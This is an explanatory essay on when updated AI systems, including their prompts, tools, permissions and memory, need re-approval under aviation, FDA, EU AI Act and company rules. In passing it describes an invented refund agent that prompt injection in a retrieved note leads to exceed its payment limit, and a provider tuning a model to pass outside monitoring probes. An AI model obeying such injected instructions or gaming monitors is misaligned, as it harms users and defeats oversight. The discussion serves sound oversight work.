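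Different rules about which changes require a new approval lead to different results in a simple case. Suppose a small company approves an assistant that reads invoices and drafts replies to suppliers. At the time of approval, the assistant can't spend money and its memory is empty. Six months later, its weights have not changed, but it has stored thousands of notes about suppliers and staff, and the company gives it permission to pay invoices of up to €500.

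### Freeze the system and approve every change

Freezing a system means nobody has to judge which changes matter. People can get this wrong, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's word limits. Freezing also keeps self-adjusting controllers from slowly drifting.

Aviation comes closest to this approach. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that covers models trained before approval and then frozen, but not models that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap for AI safety assurance, published the same year, treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which changes during use, as separate problems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the EU to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes certain new aviation rules for AI safety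 components.

Aircraft makers also need approval for changes to the software around a model. A company that copied only the practice of freezing the model would not review the changed invoice assistant, because its weights are the same. To catch the change, the company would also have to freeze prompts, documents, tools and memory. The payment permission would then need a new approval, and the company would have to switch memory off or restore the approved memory before each session. The assistant would be more predictable but would forget what it had learned about each supplier.

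A complete freeze also delays repairs. Under one, OpenAI's quick change to the system prompt of the sycophantic GPT-4o would have had to wait for approval while the faulty model stayed in use.

### Approve a plan of changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices can get future updates approved in advance by submitting a plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it as part of the application to sell the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The maker can then carry out each modification in the plan without another application.

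For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans before release. Reading scans of a different organ would be a new use that the plan doesn't cover.

The guidance applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market, from devices that resemble existing ones to those with the highest risk. It also covers labelling, quality systems and when a modification still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties.

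Because a plan describes modifications to the device, a maker could include changes to a prompt, a document index or a tool as well as to the model, if these are part of the device's software. Memory is harder to include because it grows separately for each user, not through updates that the maker can test before release. The plan could describe the rule for writing memory, but not the memories themselves.

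The approach also needs evidence that each update changed only what the plan described. Language-model updates often change more than that. Usama and Qadir found that most of the decisions changed by narrow fine-tuning were outside the declared area.

A plan for the invoice assistant could have allowed it to remember suppliers' addresses and payment terms, with regular tests on invented histories. Letting the assistant spend money would probably need a new approval unless the plan had specifically included it, because that permission changes the assistant's purpose and how much its mistakes can cost.

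### The EU's rules on substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment if the system later undergoes a "substantial modification." Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Changes foreseen in the initial assessment therefore do not require a new one.

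Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and recorded it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A customer-service agent that learns from the refunds it grants could create such a loop, although customer service is not in itself a high-risk use.

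Even a full reassessment can reuse some old evidence. The European Commission's general guide to product rules, on which the Act's concept draws, says that a maker doesn't have to redo tests of aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

The definition refers to changes to an AI system, not just its model. Schnurr suggests that official guidelines should list changes to tools, data sources, system prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to the model. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Memory is not on Schnurr's list, but Schnurr thinks the exception may cover performance changes from learning through user interactions. The exception could therefore cover a growing memory if the provider had described it in advance and it stayed within the assessed limits.

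Many ordinary changes are hard to classify as substantial or not. Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in the vendor's settings menu, which changes who gets an interview although the code and training data stay the same. Later the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what was anticipated in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe the permitted changes broadly, and a sufficiently broad description would leave few changes to assess later.

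It is also unclear when an update counts as released. Vendors often test new versions on some of their users, as Cursor and OpenAI do in A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release but generally not testing in real-world conditions, and Schnurr finds the boundary between the two uncertain.

A more serious problem appears in Schnurr's example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk from surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set alarm thresholds after the operation. System D helps allocate beds using System C's predictions. System A's vendor then recalibrates it on more recent patients under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

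The same risk score now means something slightly different. Systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them, and System C's warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor can follow the rules while the hospital's overall risk changes. A plan for System A can prevent this only if it includes tests with the systems that use System A's scores.

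Most of these rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union left Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system could probably accumulate years of memory without coming under them, because its design would stay the same.

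These rules probably wouldn't apply to the invoice assistant, since paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the company could become the provider of a high-risk system, without changing the model's weights, by turning the assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. Schnurr considers the legal position less clear when staff use a general assistant only to summarise CVs, or when an agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

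### Triggers in company frameworks and banking guidance

AI developers also decide for themselves when to repeat their evaluations for catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Permission to make payments could be such a feature, although a €500 limit makes catastrophic harm unlikely.

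The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied more on measures of capability. They called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. These thresholds can catch a model that has become more capable through better tools, but they were not designed to detect a harmful collection of notes in the memory a system keeps for one customer. Anthropic's newer checks on changes to Claude Code's system prompt are closer to what detecting such a collection would require.

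According to Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, US banking regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk in April 2026, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new version. A bank that gave a language-model agent permission to make payments would have to look elsewhere for a rule on re-approval.

The next table compares what these rules cover. The entries on memory are inferences from the general rules, most of which do not discuss memory.

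| Rule | New weights | Changed prompt, index or tool | Accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | New approval | New approval if part of the certified design | Outside EASA's 2024 paper if it amounts to learning in service |
| FDA change plan | Permitted if in the plan | Permitted if in the plan | The plan can cover the rule for writing it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change is substantial | The same test | Possibly exempt if planned and within limits |
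| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability | Significant new features | No specific trigger |
| US banking guidance, April 2026 | Outside its scope for generative and agentic AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Renew only the evidence that a change affects

Srivastava proposes Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED), a method that lets most changes go ahead but tracks which test results each change undermines. R-BED evaluates a "configured system", which includes the model's prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources and memory. For each piece of evidence, its Evidence Validity Register records the exact configuration tested, the claim that the evidence supports, a review date and the components on which the result depends.

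Someone has to label each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the register combines that label with the size of the change.

| Size of change | Effect if the dependency is critical | Effect if it is relevant | Effect if it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (a "patch") | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

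"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. The system must not have full approval while a claim about a serious or irreversible harm is unresolved.

Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note lead the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced attempts results in a payment, but with so few tests the true success rate could be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% maximum chosen beforehand. The company then adds an independent check on its server, and none of 60 further attempts succeeds. This lowers the upper bound on the success rate to 6%, which is low enough for a 30-day pilot on 5%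 of customer requests but not for full release.

For the invoice assistant, evidence about the tone of its replies could still be valid after it gets permission to make payments. Evidence that malicious invoices were harmless might no longer be valid if it relied on the assistant being unable to spend money. The company would also need evidence for new claims, such as that no invoice can trigger a payment above €500. Ordinary software could enforce that limit, and a change to the assistant's memory would not weaken it. But the limit would not stop the assistant from paying a fraudulent invoice for €400.

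The register deals less well with six months of memory. An assistant that writes 20 notes a day makes about 3,600 very small changes in that time. Where memory is only a "relevant" dependency, none of these changes affects the evidence, even though the memory has grown from nothing to thousands of entries. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model how small changes accumulate and recommends that each organisation set a limit. For example, the company could retest after every 500 notes, but nobody knows whether 500 is too many.

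The permission can also change the effect of an old note. Suppose the assistant wrote "settle Hansen's invoices without delay" when it could only draft emails. The note was harmless then, but it may now lead the assistant to pay a fake invoice in Hansen's name without checking it. The note's text hasn't changed, so a search for recent changes to memory would miss it. The register would flag the old memory tests only if someone had listed permissions among their dependencies.

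The method therefore depends on nearly complete records, as the repair of faulty memories does. Srivastava calls it a proposal, reports no trial on a real system and does not know how much work keeping the records would take. The register exists only in a demonstration script for the invented example.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can help a company decide which evidence to renew because it shows which conclusions depend on which tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U".

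To make the argument, the company shows that it followed its change procedure and could reverse the update. It compares the new version with the old one on safety tests and checks that its regular safety measurements are still within limits it set beforehand. It also records who approved the revised case. The same argument applies to new data, tools and surrounding software as well as retrained models.

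The pattern's requirement of "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version is too weak, because a worse version can easily pass when the test is small. If the old version fails 2 of 100 test cases and the new one fails 6, the difference isn't statistically significant, although the observed failure rate has tripled. For systems without a clear standard of correct behaviour, Lee and colleagues use a stronger test, which requires statistical confidence that any increase in risk is below a chosen margin. The same test would suit updates, provided the company also compares each version with a fixed earlier one to catch slow declines.

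Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build on models owned by others, who may update them without notice. Such a company may not know that there is an update U to argue about.

### Knowing which version someone approved

Each of these approaches requires a way to tell whether the system in use is the one someone approved. A version number or checksum is usually enough for ordinary software, but the public name of a hosted AI model can refer to different weights, prompts, filters and software at different times or for different users.

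*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) tests whether information from the provider solves the problem. One of OpenAI's interfaces attaches a "system fingerprint" to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, always using the same account and request settings.

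Responses under each model name carried between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The lowest figure was for a dated version of GPT-4o, which developers would expect to stay fixed, and even there the most common fingerprint accounted for only 18.8% of responses. A fingerprint can also change with the hardware or serving software, so 37 fingerprints don't imply 37 sets of weights. But outsiders can't tell which differences matter. A company that required a new approval for every new fingerprint would be approving changes constantly, but if it ignored fingerprints, it could miss a real change. OpenAI has since marked the feature as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

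The uncertainty can hinder regulators too. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

Outsiders could detect changes to a provider's model in two ways. The provider could run the model on protected hardware that signs each response together with proof of the exact configuration. This would reveal any change, but it requires the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that does not yet exist at commercial scale. Alternatively, outsiders could send the model the same questions at intervals and look for changes in its answers. They would not need the provider's help, but they would get only a probability that the model was the same, and a provider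 who recognised the questions could tune the model to answer them as before.

The company with the invoice assistant can keep exact records of its own prompts, permissions and memory, but if it rents the model, it may have only the provider's word that the weights have not changed. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on what information and technical access they will provide, which could include notice of changes. A company whose assistant only pays invoices would have to negotiate such an agreement itself.
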